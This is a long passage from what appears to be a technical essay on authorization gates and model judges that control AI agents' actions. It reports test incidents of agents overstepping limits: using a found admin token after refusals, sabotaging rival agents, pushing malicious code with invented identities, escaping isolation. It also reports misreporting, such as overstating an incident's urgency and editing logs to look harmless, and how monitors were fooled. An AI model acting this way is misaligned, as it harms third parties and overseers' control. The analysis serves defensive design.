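| Looked up | The supplier's status, for R1 | Anyone who can edit the register |
| Computed | The sum already paid today, for R2 | Anyone who can add, change or suppress an entry in the payment record |
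| Judged | Whether an email reveals a bid, for R5 | Anyone whose text reaches the judge, including the agent and its suppliers |

Ordinary access control can protect the register and the payment record, but not a judged attribute, because the agent writes the email that the judge reads. A rule that every action must serve the user's purpose is even harder to enforce, because the judge must also work out what the user meant.

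Some rules that seem to need a judge can be checked without one. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) covers 2,160 runs of customer-service agents, 120 of them labeled by humans. In 11 cases, the agent had committed to a change prematurely. Most model judges passed 10 or 11 of these, and the judge with the strongest model passed 6. When that judge also had the policy document, it caught all 11 but rejected most of the correct runs. A minimal check of the recorded tool calls, without a model, did about as well as the strongest judge.

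### Withholding a fact to gain access

A gate can also make a wrong decision because a fact is missing. In attribute hiding, withholding a fact turns a refusal into a grant. *Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance* (Griesmayer and Morisset, 2013) gives the example of an organization in which nobody may review a document from a person of the same nationality. For a document submitted by an Austrian, one version of the policy refuses Austrians and admits everyone else. It refuses a reviewer who declares both French and Austrian citizenship, but admits the same reviewer if the request omits the Austrian citizenship.

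A policy p is resistant to attribute hiding if, for all requests q and q′ with q′ ⊆ q:

p(q′) = permit ⇒ p(q) = permit

Here q′ contains some or all of the facts in q. If the policy permits a request, it must still permit that request when someone adds more facts.

A second version of the policy admits reviewers who are French and refuses everyone else. It is resistant, which guarantees only that nobody gains by hiding a fact. It still breaks the organization's rule, because it admits the reviewer with both citizenships even when the reviewer discloses both.

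Griesmayer and Morisset's tool first searches for a counterexample. With 193 nationalities there are 2¹⁹³ possible combinations, but a policy that mentions only Austria treats all other nationalities alike, so the tool needs just four requests: no nationality, Austrian only, another nationality only, or both. It also needs to remove only one fact at a time. Even so, the search time grows exponentially with the number of values the policy mentions. If the tool finds no counterexample, it tries to build a formal proof from the policy's structure. It proved resistance for all 957 resistant policies in a set of very small random ones, but for only 503 of 861 in a set of larger ones.

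A company can avoid the search by writing rules that test only whether facts are present and refuse by default. *PTaCL* (2011), which introduced the policy language that the tool analyzes, adds that the gate must then refuse whenever the result is inconclusive. Widely used languages don't enforce these restrictions. *Towards A Generic Formal Framework for Access Control Systems* (2012) cites a finding that under version 2.0 of the XACML standard, an incomplete request may succeed where the complete one would fail.

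For R5, "block attachments labeled confidential" is open to attribute hiding, because an agent can paste the contents into a new file that lacks the label. "Send only attachments labeled as cleared for release" resists this, but it blocks every harmless file that nobody has labeled. R2 has a similar weakness, since a payment missing from the record lowers the total and can lead the gate to grant a request it would otherwise refuse. The gate should therefore record payments itself instead of relying on the agent to report them.

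### The trade-off between misses and false blocks

A judge often gives each action a risk score, and the gate blocks every action that scores at or above a threshold. Suppose a judge scores 100 emails that reveal a bid and 100 that don't (the numbers are invented):

| Score | Emails that reveal a bid | Harmless emails |
|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 5 |
| Medium | 25 | 25 |
| Low | 5 | 70 |

If the gate blocks only emails with high scores, it misses 30% of the leaks and blocks 5% of the harmless emails. If it also blocks emails with medium scores, it misses 5% of the leaks and blocks 30% of the harmless emails. It has to block every email to catch every leak.

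Ray uses a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, to show that this trade-off limits every gate with the same information. The lowest possible false-block rate is:

roc(β) = min P(block | the action complies), subject to P(allow | the action breaks the rule) ≤ β

Here β is the miss rate the company will tolerate, and the minimum covers all gates that use the same information, including those that decide partly at random. The best gate blocks an action when the information is sufficiently more likely to come from a violation than from a compliant action. No software added around the judge can cut misses to 5% with fewer than 30% false blocks if it uses only the scores in the table.

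A gate can judge actions better if it gets more information. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of identical tool calls, where one call in each pair was instructed by the user and the other by untrusted tool output. A judge that sees only the call can't do better than chance. When the judges also saw the source of the instruction, a model with 7 billion parameters ranked the unauthorized call as riskier in 116 pairs. A model with 3 billion did so in only 15 and rated the two calls equally risky in the rest, so whether the extra information helps depends on the judge.

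A second judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem either, because it adds nothing if both judges fail on the same emails. Suppose each judge misses 10% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of compliant actions, and the gate blocks an action whenever either judge flags it. Depending on how much their errors overlap, the pair misses between 0% and 10% of violations and blocks between 5% and 10% of compliant actions.

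### How misses add up over a task

A low miss rate per action can still mean a high risk over a whole task. If an agent attempts H violations and the gate misses each with probability β, independently of the others, the chance that at least one gets through is:

R = 1 − (1 − β)ᴴ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of being missed, independently of the others, the chance of at least one miss in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep that chance at 5%, the miss rate would have to be about 0.05% per attempt.

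These figures assume that every action is an attempted violation. If each of 500 actions has a 1% chance of being an attempted violation, the chance that the same judge misses at least one is about 4.9%. The judge's errors may also not be independent. An agent that resends the same email will probably get the same answer each time, and an attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it.

### Calibration that may block everything

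The company could choose its threshold by testing the judge on known violations. Ray uses a method called conformal calibration, which gives a guarantee without any assumption about how the scores are distributed. The company collects n violating actions, ranks their scores from lowest to highest, and sets the threshold at the score in position:

k = ⌊(n + 1) × δ / H⌋

Here δ is the acceptable chance of at least one miss in a task, H is the number of steps, and the brackets mean rounding down. If k is zero, the gate blocks everything.

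For a task with 100 steps and a 5% limit, the company needs at least 1,999 examples of violations before the method gives any other answer. Few companies have that many recorded leaks. Calibrating on whole tasks removes the division by H, so 19 tasks could be enough if they are representative of the tasks the agent will perform.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration samples and tasks, and it depends on future violations resembling the examples. An attacker can break that assumption, and Ray found that most of the judges tested missed more violations when shown misleading text.

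Ray tested 23 judges on 132 items from AgentDojo, of which 97 were ordinary user tasks and 35 were attackers' goals, counted as violations. With a 5% limit on misses, all 23 judges blocked everything, because calibration used only half of the violations, which was too few to set a threshold. With a 10% limit, a gate using Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of the violations but blocked 78% of the ordinary tasks. With a 20% limit, it missed about 14% of the violations, but the sample was so small that the true rate could have been as high as 26%.

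The 78% is partly due to the judges seeing only a short instruction, without the agent's earlier steps, and to some of the attackers' goals looking like normal requests. On a separate set of 60 tool calls written for the study, a 7-billion-parameter judge with the same 10% limit blocked only 3% of the compliant calls. A company therefore has to test a judge on its own rule and emails.

### Blocking changes what the agent does next

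All these calculations treat the agent's proposals as fixed, but an agent that can't send one email may write another. Ray shows why this matters with two systems that behave identically without a gate. After a block, the first always proposes something harmless, while the second may propose another violation. A gate that must never miss a violation has to keep blocking the second system but can let the first continue. Both systems produce the same recordings when run without a gate, so the company can't use those recordings to work out how many false blocks to expect.

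A gate can also use its own earlier decisions. Ray calculated the best possible gates for a small two-step model in which an agent tries again after a block. With the risk limited to 5%, a gate that took the earlier score and decision into account wrongly blocked an average of 0.55 actions per task. The average was 0.86 for a gate that used only the current score and the step number, and 1.14 for one with a fixed threshold.

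In a test with a real agent, Ray ran a 7-billion-parameter model on AgentDojo tasks containing hidden attacks, with and without a gate:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 of 949 | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 30 of 949 | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 4 of 949 | 18.0% |

The smaller judge prevented most attacks by blocking most calls. On office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, it blocked 85% of calls and cut task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. The larger judge's reduction in attacks could have been chance. It also had a higher threshold, so the table doesn't show that smaller judges are safer.

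Ray then compared 389 matched pairs of runs. With the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 only with it. With the lighter gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Some of these differences may be random variation between runs, but Ray attributes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate to blocks that led the agent to act differently.

More capable agents also try something else when they are refused. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes a gate that refused a coding agent access to an administrative function seven times. The agent tried every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file, and then told the user what it had done. This was uncommon, as the gate refused requests in only 5 of 90 steps.

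### Results with stronger judges

Many of Ray's judges were small open models from 2024, including all those that gated the real agent's actions. Even the most recent, such as Claude Opus 4.5, are about a year old. Companies have since used stronger judges to gate the actions of coding agents.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that reviews commands before they run. OpenAI has a similar feature, and *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests with GPT-5.4 Thinking. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test of Anthropic's feature, using 128 prompts that left the limits of the user's permission unclear. In *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026), open models received 1,215 requests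 together with the formal policies and facts that determine the answer.

| Judge | Violations tested | Misses | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first stage only | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Anthropic, both stages | The same | 17% | 0.4% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Synthetic actions that went too far | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Ji and colleagues | Actions under unclear permissions | 81.0% | 19.8% |
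| Jing and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B | 448 requests that a formal policy forbids | 0.2% | 1.3% |

The two companies' judges have far lower false-block rates than Ray's gates. A rate of 0.4% would mean about two false blocks in a task with 500 reviewed calls. The miss rates are less reassuring. Anthropic's 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

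Anthropic's two stages show the trade-off in a deployed product. The first stage decides quickly and leans toward blocking. The second reasons through only the actions the first flagged, so it can remove false blocks but can't catch anything the first missed. It also releases some of the dangerous actions the first flagged. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not clearly agreed to overwrite the project's history.

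This may explain much of the 81% in the independent test, which was designed to make consent unclear. Some of the missed actions never reached the judge, because the product allows file edits inside the project without review. Among the actions that did reach it, the judge missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked and blocked 31.9% of those it should have allowed. A company with vague instructions should expect results closer to these.

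Human reviewers might not do better. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each received one dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. Of the testers, 13.6% refused it, while the judge blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an employee would.

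In Jing and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one request when it was the only judge. A second judge, gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI built to apply written policies, caught that error but also rejected 171 lawful requests that Qwen had approved. When the weaker Qwen3.5-9B judged first and Qwen3.5-27B judged second, the second judge caught 260 of 261 wrong approvals and rejected only eight lawful requests that the first had approved.

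They also found that a block may not reflect any judgment. In another test, they asked Qwen3.5-9B to justify its decisions in a fixed format. It gave no usable answer for 117 to 124 of 160 requests, and the gate blocked all of these. A test that counted only prevented violations would have scored the format errors as successes.

### Judging less

If better judges still make mistakes, the company can leave less to their judgment. Ray recommends fixed rules wherever a program can check the facts, and a judge only for the rest. ActGov similarly has a model fill in single facts for its fixed rules.

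Experiments by Jing and colleagues support part of this approach. The researchers wrote rules over recorded facts, such as who had granted a permission and whether it was still active, for 50 scenarios with 200 expert labels. Two separate programs applied the rules and reproduced all 198 labels that the rules could settle. The other two labels depended on interpreting who had issued an approval. But the researchers entered the facts themselves, so the result doesn't show that a model would extract them correctly.

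Looking up facts can also help a judge without replacing it. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's judge with synthetic cases. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the judge more facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public and whether it contained unsaved work. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic shows its judge the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. This prevents the agent from arguing for its own action and keeps most injected text away from the judge. In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and results made the judge worse at catching actions that went too far. But without them, the judge can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a database or made it up.

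Extracting facts for fixed rules moves errors into the extraction step, where the company can measure them, but doesn't remove them. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) tests a gate that compares each access request from a browser agent with a record of what the task permits. With a correct record, the gate admitted all 73 authorized runs and rejected all five approvals for the wrong account. In ordinary use, some component would have to extract that record from the user's request, and each of its errors would cause a wrong block or admission.

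For R5, the gate could first look up the recipient and allow every email to a colleague. It could then check the record of which files the agent had used, and search the text for the exact amounts of past bids. That search would catch "under 80,000" but not "a fifth less than your last offer". For the remaining emails, a model could answer one question: "Does this text state or imply another supplier's price?" The answer is still a judgment, but the company can test such answers with examples more easily than answers to "Is this confidential?"

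Fixed rules can greatly reduce the number of harmless actions the judge blocks. Suppose the agent sends 200 harmless emails a day and the judge wrongly blocks 5% of those it reads. If the judge reads them all, it blocks ten a day. If fixed rules settle 190 of them, the judge reads only the other ten and blocks one every two days. The fixed rules will make mistakes too, such as when a colleague's address forwards to an outsider, but the company can find and correct these in its own records.

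The company could go further and let the agent send outsiders only fixed messages, with the invoice number, amount and payment date filled in from the payment system. These emails have no free text that could reveal a bid, so the gate can enforce R5 without a judge. That would work for payment notices, but a person or a judge would have to read the agent's reply to any unexpected question from a supplier.

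## Where authorization fails against a capable, goal-directed agent

Sending payment notices from fixed templates protects the bids only if the agent has no way to reach a supplier except email. If it can also open a browser, it can write to the supplier through a web form that the gate never checks. The earlier sections relied on five assumptions of this kind, and a capable, persistent agent makes each less likely to hold. They assumed that the agent's permissions match what the company wants, that the company knows every account and machine the agent can use, that the task stays the same, that every way the agent can cause an effect passes through a gate, and that the gate itself works.

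Agents break these assumptions for different reasons. Someone may mislead the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a supplier's email. The agent may overreach, taking steps nobody approved because they help it finish its task. Or it may deliberately work against the policy, looking for ways around the gate and hiding what it does. The AgentDojo tests described earlier covered misled agents, while most of the newer evidence concerns overreach.

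### Permissions that are broader than the task

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, discovered that agents in its own tests had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. The tests were 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks, using seven models. AISI had left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full abilities. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

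The agents used internet connections that the access rules allowed, and none escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it ran. In terms of the access matrix, AISI had given each agent rights over every site on the internet when it only wanted the agents to download software. The instructions didn't forbid deceiving outsiders, because with earlier models it hadn't been clear that such a rule was needed.

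Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, in 9 of its 43 runs, and the other two came from one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. In some runs, a mistake in the task description led the agent to believe no permitted solution existed, but agents also overreached in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI can't yet say to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise.

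Anthropic examined four similar incidents, in which a misconfiguration gave its models internet access during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access but didn't say which systems they were allowed to attack. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's systems and the company had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with added clues that the attack was unauthorized, the model went ahead significantly less often. An agent that reasons this way can take overly broad permissions as evidence that its actions are authorized.

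Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure, as opposed to a containment failure, in which an agent defeats a security control. Bhushan, who designs identity systems for companies, recommends narrowing authority each time one agent or program hands work to another. AISI is adding fine-grained network controls to these tests, along with monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Such controls have to cover what an agent does on a site as well as which sites it visits. GitHub, where the agent proposed its malicious code, is also a common source of tools, so a simple list of permitted sites would probably have let the proposal through.

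Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, measured overreach under controlled conditions. Companies usually grant permissions by role but assign work by task, so an agent can often act on work that belongs to another agent. Kanchi counts a violation when an action passes three tests:

permitted ∧ ¬within_delegation ∧ changed_state

The system allows the action, but the action is outside the agent's assignment and changes something that belongs to the other agent. Ordinary code checks this against a written record of who owns what, so nobody has to judge the agent's intentions.

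In the main experiment, two agents running the same model each prepared a software release on a shared system. They competed for the same machines, and each could cancel or restart the other's jobs. In some conditions an agent's reward depended only on its own score S. In the others it depended on the difference between the two scores:

R = 50 + (S_own − S_other) / 2

An agent that scores 0 while its rival scores 100 gets a reward of 0. If it sabotages the rival so that both score 0, it gets 50. Kanchi also varied whether the agent's list of possible actions included the sabotage, and whether the list said what it would achieve. The table shows in how many of 52 runs an agent interfered with the other's release.

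| Reward | Sabotage in the list of actions | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score only | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own score only | Listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own score only | Listed with its result | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Difference in scores | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference in scores | Listed | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Difference in scores | Listed with its result | 18 | 52 | 48 |

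The agents had the same permissions and tools in every condition, including the tool needed for the sabotage, but none tried it when the list omitted it. GLM-5's zeros are weaker evidence because it often returned no text in these conditions. A company can probably reduce overreach by not showing agents what they could do to each other's work. But this isn't a control, and the agents in AISI's test overreached without such a list.

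Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, never interfered in 100 runs across this and a second environment. Their stated reasons were mostly harm and fairness, and much less often whose work it was. They might therefore still overreach where nobody seems to get hurt.

Kanchi tested two repairs in the second environment, where each agent has a security incident to resolve and both need the same slot. One is a fixed rule that blocks any action on an incident assigned to someone else, much like R7. The other is a language model that checks each call against the same record of assignments. Without a repair, Sonnet 4.5 interfered in 27 of 40 runs, and in 15 of the runs the other agent missed a deadline it could have met. DeepSeek interfered in 24 runs, with 14 missed deadlines. Both repairs stopped all interference, and only one missed deadline remained. The fixed rule was certain to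 stop the interference, because it blocks exactly the actions that Kanchi's detector counts as interference.

In the run that still missed a deadline, an agent had obtained the slot by overstating how serious its own incident was. Neither repair prevents this, because the agent acts only on its own incident. A purchasing sub-agent could similarly mark its invoices as urgent and use up the day's 5,000 euros before the other sub-agents can pay theirs. Every payment would comply with R2 and R7. The company could take due dates from the invoice records instead, but first it would have to notice that the gate was relying on what the sub-agent reported. Kanchi leaves open how to find a trustworthy source for such facts in general. The experiment also used a simple record in which every resource had one owner, and real assignments are often less clear.

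### Accounts and machines acquired during the task

An access matrix lists only the objects an administrator knows about, but an agent can acquire others. In AISI's test, one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, and later agents working on the same challenge found and used them. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model registered its own account and used credentials it had obtained from someone else's system.

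The purchasing agent could cause a similar problem innocently. Suppose it signs up for a free trial of a service that reads scanned invoices. It spends nothing, so R2 doesn't apply, and no other rule mentions the service. But the agent now has an account on an outside server, and may be able to use it to share whatever it uploads.

Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* that checking a purchase doesn't establish what the purchased resource can do. In their example, a task allows an agent to spend 20 dollars on one isolated computer that can only read data. The price, order and delivery are correct, but the computer arrives with an administrator's credentials and access to outside networks. A refund creates a different problem because it restores the budget without canceling the credential, so the agent could buy again and hold two credentials.

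Their system divides an acquisition into six steps:

propose → reserve → dispatch → quarantine → resolve → activate

The agent proposes the purchase, and a broker reserves the money and sends the order. The broker quarantines whatever comes back and checks with the provider what the new resource can do. It activates the resource only if the resource, combined with everything else the agent has, fits the task's limits. A limit might allow an agent to read sensitive data or to publish, but not both. The broker also groups accounts by who controls them, so an agent can't get four free machines by signing up under four names. The agent never receives the credential, only a handle that works through the broker.

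Zhu and Wang tested the design on 60 scripted cases covering paid services, usage quotas, computers, credentials and sub-agents. The system accepted all 20 harmless cases and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Six narrower checks, such as checking only the amount or only the scope of the login token, accepted all 60. Because Zhu and Wang wrote the cases to pass these narrower checks, the comparison doesn't measure how often real budget or login checks fail. Processing a case took a median of about 2 milliseconds, excluding storage, the network and the provider.

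The main obstacle to using the system is missing information. Zhu and Wang looked for 39 facts required for activation in 32 parts of public specifications and a benchmark, including the Model Context Protocol and standards for agent payments. No part supplied all 39, and the fact was unavailable in 1,230 of the 1,248 checks. A company would have to get most of the facts from each provider separately, and anything it couldn't establish would stay in quarantine.

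The broker also covers only acquisitions that pass through it. Zhu and Wang exclude general command-line access and direct network connections from their guarantee, and an agent that signed up for something on its own initiative would probably use one of these.

### Subgoals that change the task

A long task rarely stays as the manager set it, because the agent breaks it into subgoals and revises them when something fails. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an extreme case from internal tests, in which some agents dropped their own tasks and pursued aims they shared with other agents.

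*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) treats a change of plan as something that needs its own authorization. In its example, an agent has to find out why a software release failed. The agent is allowed to select an unreviewed version, record a review, and send customers to the selected version, but not to send customers to a version that nobody has reviewed. After selecting an unreviewed version, the agent replaces its goal with getting the service to respond, and its new plan leaves out the review. A gate with a record of earlier steps could stop the final action, as with other cumulative violations, but Zhu and Wang's system rejects the new plan before the agent acts on it.

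To make this possible, a person or a trusted policy service first approves a structured description of the task. It lists the required result, the forbidden states, the available resources, any outstanding duties and the permitted sequences of actions. Each new subgoal then has to meet a condition that amounts to:

ways of completing the subgoal ⊆ ways of continuing that the task still permits

The agent's explanation in ordinary language has no effect on the decision. If the policy or a relevant fact has changed since the agent made its plan, the system suspends the task until it gets a new authorization. If the system can't reach a decision, it doesn't allow the change.

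The tests used 48 pairs of scripted workflows, half of them modeled on tasks from public benchmarks. One workflow in each pair stayed within the task and the other drifted. Every control let all 48 harmless workflows finish, and the table shows the results for the 48 that drifted.

| Control | Drifted workflows allowed without objection | Workflows that reached a forbidden state |
|---|---|---|
| A list of permitted actions | 44 | 33 |
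| A list of actions and resources for each goal | 39 | 33 |
| A check of each step against its stated purpose | 39 | 33 |
| A check of the final result | 11 | 33, all detected too late |
| A check of the history and the full plan | 11 | 0 |
| Zhu and Wang's full system | 0 | 0 |

Checking the history together with the plan was enough to prevent every forbidden state. The 11 workflows that this check allowed involved extra resources, outdated evidence or missing evidence about how subtasks combine. Zhu and Wang didn't give the check that information, so it could not reject them.

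Each decision took less than 0.1 milliseconds at the median, but combining the plans of several sub-agents can require far more work. If their actions can occur in any order relative to one another, the number of possible sequences is:

(ℓ₁ + … + ℓₘ)! / (ℓ₁! × … × ℓₘ!)

Here m is the number of sub-agents and each ℓ is the number of actions in one sub-agent's plan. Two sub-agents with four payments each can interleave them in 70 ways, and three in 34,650. The prototype makes no decision when there are more than 4,096 interleavings.

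Describing the task is likely to be even harder. A description loose enough to cover a vague task such as "deal with the inbox" would also let the agent drift far from that task. The system restricts the agent's actions but not its goals, so an agent with a different goal could submit an acceptable plan and pursue that goal through permitted actions. The tests don't show how often a real agent's changes of plan would fit an approved description, because no live model proposed the subgoals.

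### Several routes to the same effect

An agent that uses a computer can often get the same result in several ways. To give someone access to a folder, it might click through a dialog, type a command, call the program's API (its interface for other software), run a script or use a tool offered through the Model Context Protocol. An authorization check on the dialog alone doesn't cover the other four methods.

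Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, listed 12 kinds of effect, such as deleting a document or sending a message, with these five routes to each. They then compared controls on 1,732 scripted scenarios:

| Control | Scenarios decided correctly |
|---|---|
| A guard on one interface | 576 (33%) |
| A check that relevant facts have not changed | 672 (39%) |
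| The same policy on every interface | 1,440 (83%) |
| Zhu and Wang's full protocol | 1,732 (100%) |

Putting the same policy on every interface solved most of the problem but still produced wrong decisions in 292 scenarios. In 96 of them, the facts changed between approval and commit. In another 100, the agent read something confidential through one interface and tried to send it out through another. In the remaining 96, the agent got approval for one route and then used a different one, which matters because routes can have different defaults. A command might share a folder and all its subfolders, while the dialog shares only the folder. Under the full protocol, switching routes cancels the approval, and the agent has to request a new one.

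These percentages depend on the mix of scenarios Zhu and Wang chose. The simplified controls are parts of their own protocol, so the figures aren't a ranking of real products.

To check that no listed route avoids the gate, Zhu and Wang represent the system as a network of points. Every path π from a point where the agent can make a request to a point where the effect occurs must meet this condition:

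points(π) ∩ gates ≠ ∅

Deleting the gates from the network should leave no path. Zhu and Wang introduced 24 faults into the description of the system, including five paths around the gate, and the check caught them all.

But the check covers only routes that someone has listed. The guarantee excludes free-form shell commands, which coding agents use for much of their work, because the system can't reliably determine what an arbitrary command will do. An operating-system monitor such as ActPlane could cover some of what these commands do.

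Zhu and Wang recommend starting the list from the services that produce lasting effects and working backward. For payments, this may make a complete list unnecessary. If the gate is the only component that holds the key to the bank account, every payment route passes through it, including routes nobody thought of. The company can't protect confidential text in the same way, because text can leave through any connection the agent can open.

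### When the gate itself fails

All these repairs need a gate that the agent can't disable or avoid. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27 and on-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation. Monitoring that only raises alerts depends on someone making the right decision about them.

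OpenAI warns that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon have comparable abilities to find and exploit software flaws. Anderson wanted the monitor to be small enough for people to check completely, and a payment gate can be that small. But the gate also depends on an operating system, a database and a network that nobody has checked completely, and an exploitable flaw in any of them might let an agent bypass the gate. Until recently, a company could assume that its purchasing agent would never find such a flaw, but OpenAI's warning weakens that assumption.

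Defenders can use the same models to search their own systems for flaws before an agent runs on them. This probably favors the defender where the gate is small and the company controls its code. It helps less with purchased software, because the company has to wait for the supplier to fix each flaw before it can install the fix, and the agent may be running in the meantime.

The incidents show what models can do, but not how often a purchasing agent would attempt the same things. The models were working on cybersecurity exercises with reduced safeguards. AISI sees no clear indication of similar activity outside tests, and Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use.

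A gate that relies on a language model can also fail without a software flaw. Anthropic tested several monitors on its three main incidents. Monitors that read the agent's reasoning would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the reasoning led them to conclude that the systems were simulated. The judge in Claude Code, which does not read the agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three incidents. Anthropic says its newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, catch these behaviors reliably.

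A company can limit the damage by running the gate on a separate machine with its own credentials, so that an agent that breaks out of its sandbox still doesn't have the credentials for the bank account. It can also ask the bank to enforce a separate daily limit. An agent would then have to defeat the bank's systems as well as the company's to exceed 5,000 euros.

### What a hard limit guarantees

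Defenders of access control can reply that a hard limit on money or access works whatever the agent intends, as long as the agent has no way around it. If the bank refuses to pay out more than 5,000 euros a day, the agent can't exceed that limit, whether a supplier has misled it, it is overreaching or it is trying to steal.

The incidents support this argument. Anthropic believes none of its four would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Without a network connection, the models could not have reached a real company. The models' restraint was much less dependable. When Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 would take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models,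 Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, still acted harmfully about 30% of the time.

There is less evidence about agents that deliberately work against a policy:

| Evidence | Misled by others | Overreaching | Working against the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's test | Later agents followed instructions that an earlier one left | Yes | Some signs: one agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless |
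| Kanchi's experiments | Excluded | Yes | Not tested |
| Anthropic's incidents | No | Yes | Anthropic found no attempts to evade oversight |
| OpenAI's incident | Some agents adopted goals from others | Yes | Agents circumvented controls, mainly in pursuit of their tasks |
| Zhu and Wang's three papers | Scripted requests only | Scripted requests only | Scripted requests only |

Zhu and Wang assume that an attacker may fully control the agent's planning, so their designs are meant to withstand a hostile agent. But none of these studies tested a proposed repair against a live model that had the goal of getting past it and could keep trying. That gap matters most for judges, since a persistent agent can try many wordings. It matters less for a spending limit, because the hundredth request for 6,000 euros fails for the same reason as the first.

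A spending limit reduces how much harm an agent can do but doesn't prevent it. Under R2, an agent could pay approved suppliers 5,000 euros a day that the company doesn't owe them, or 100,000 euros over 20 working days, before anyone noticed. The equivalent hard limit for confidential bids, suggested for R6, is to keep them away from the agent, but that isn't possible when the agent's job is to compare them.
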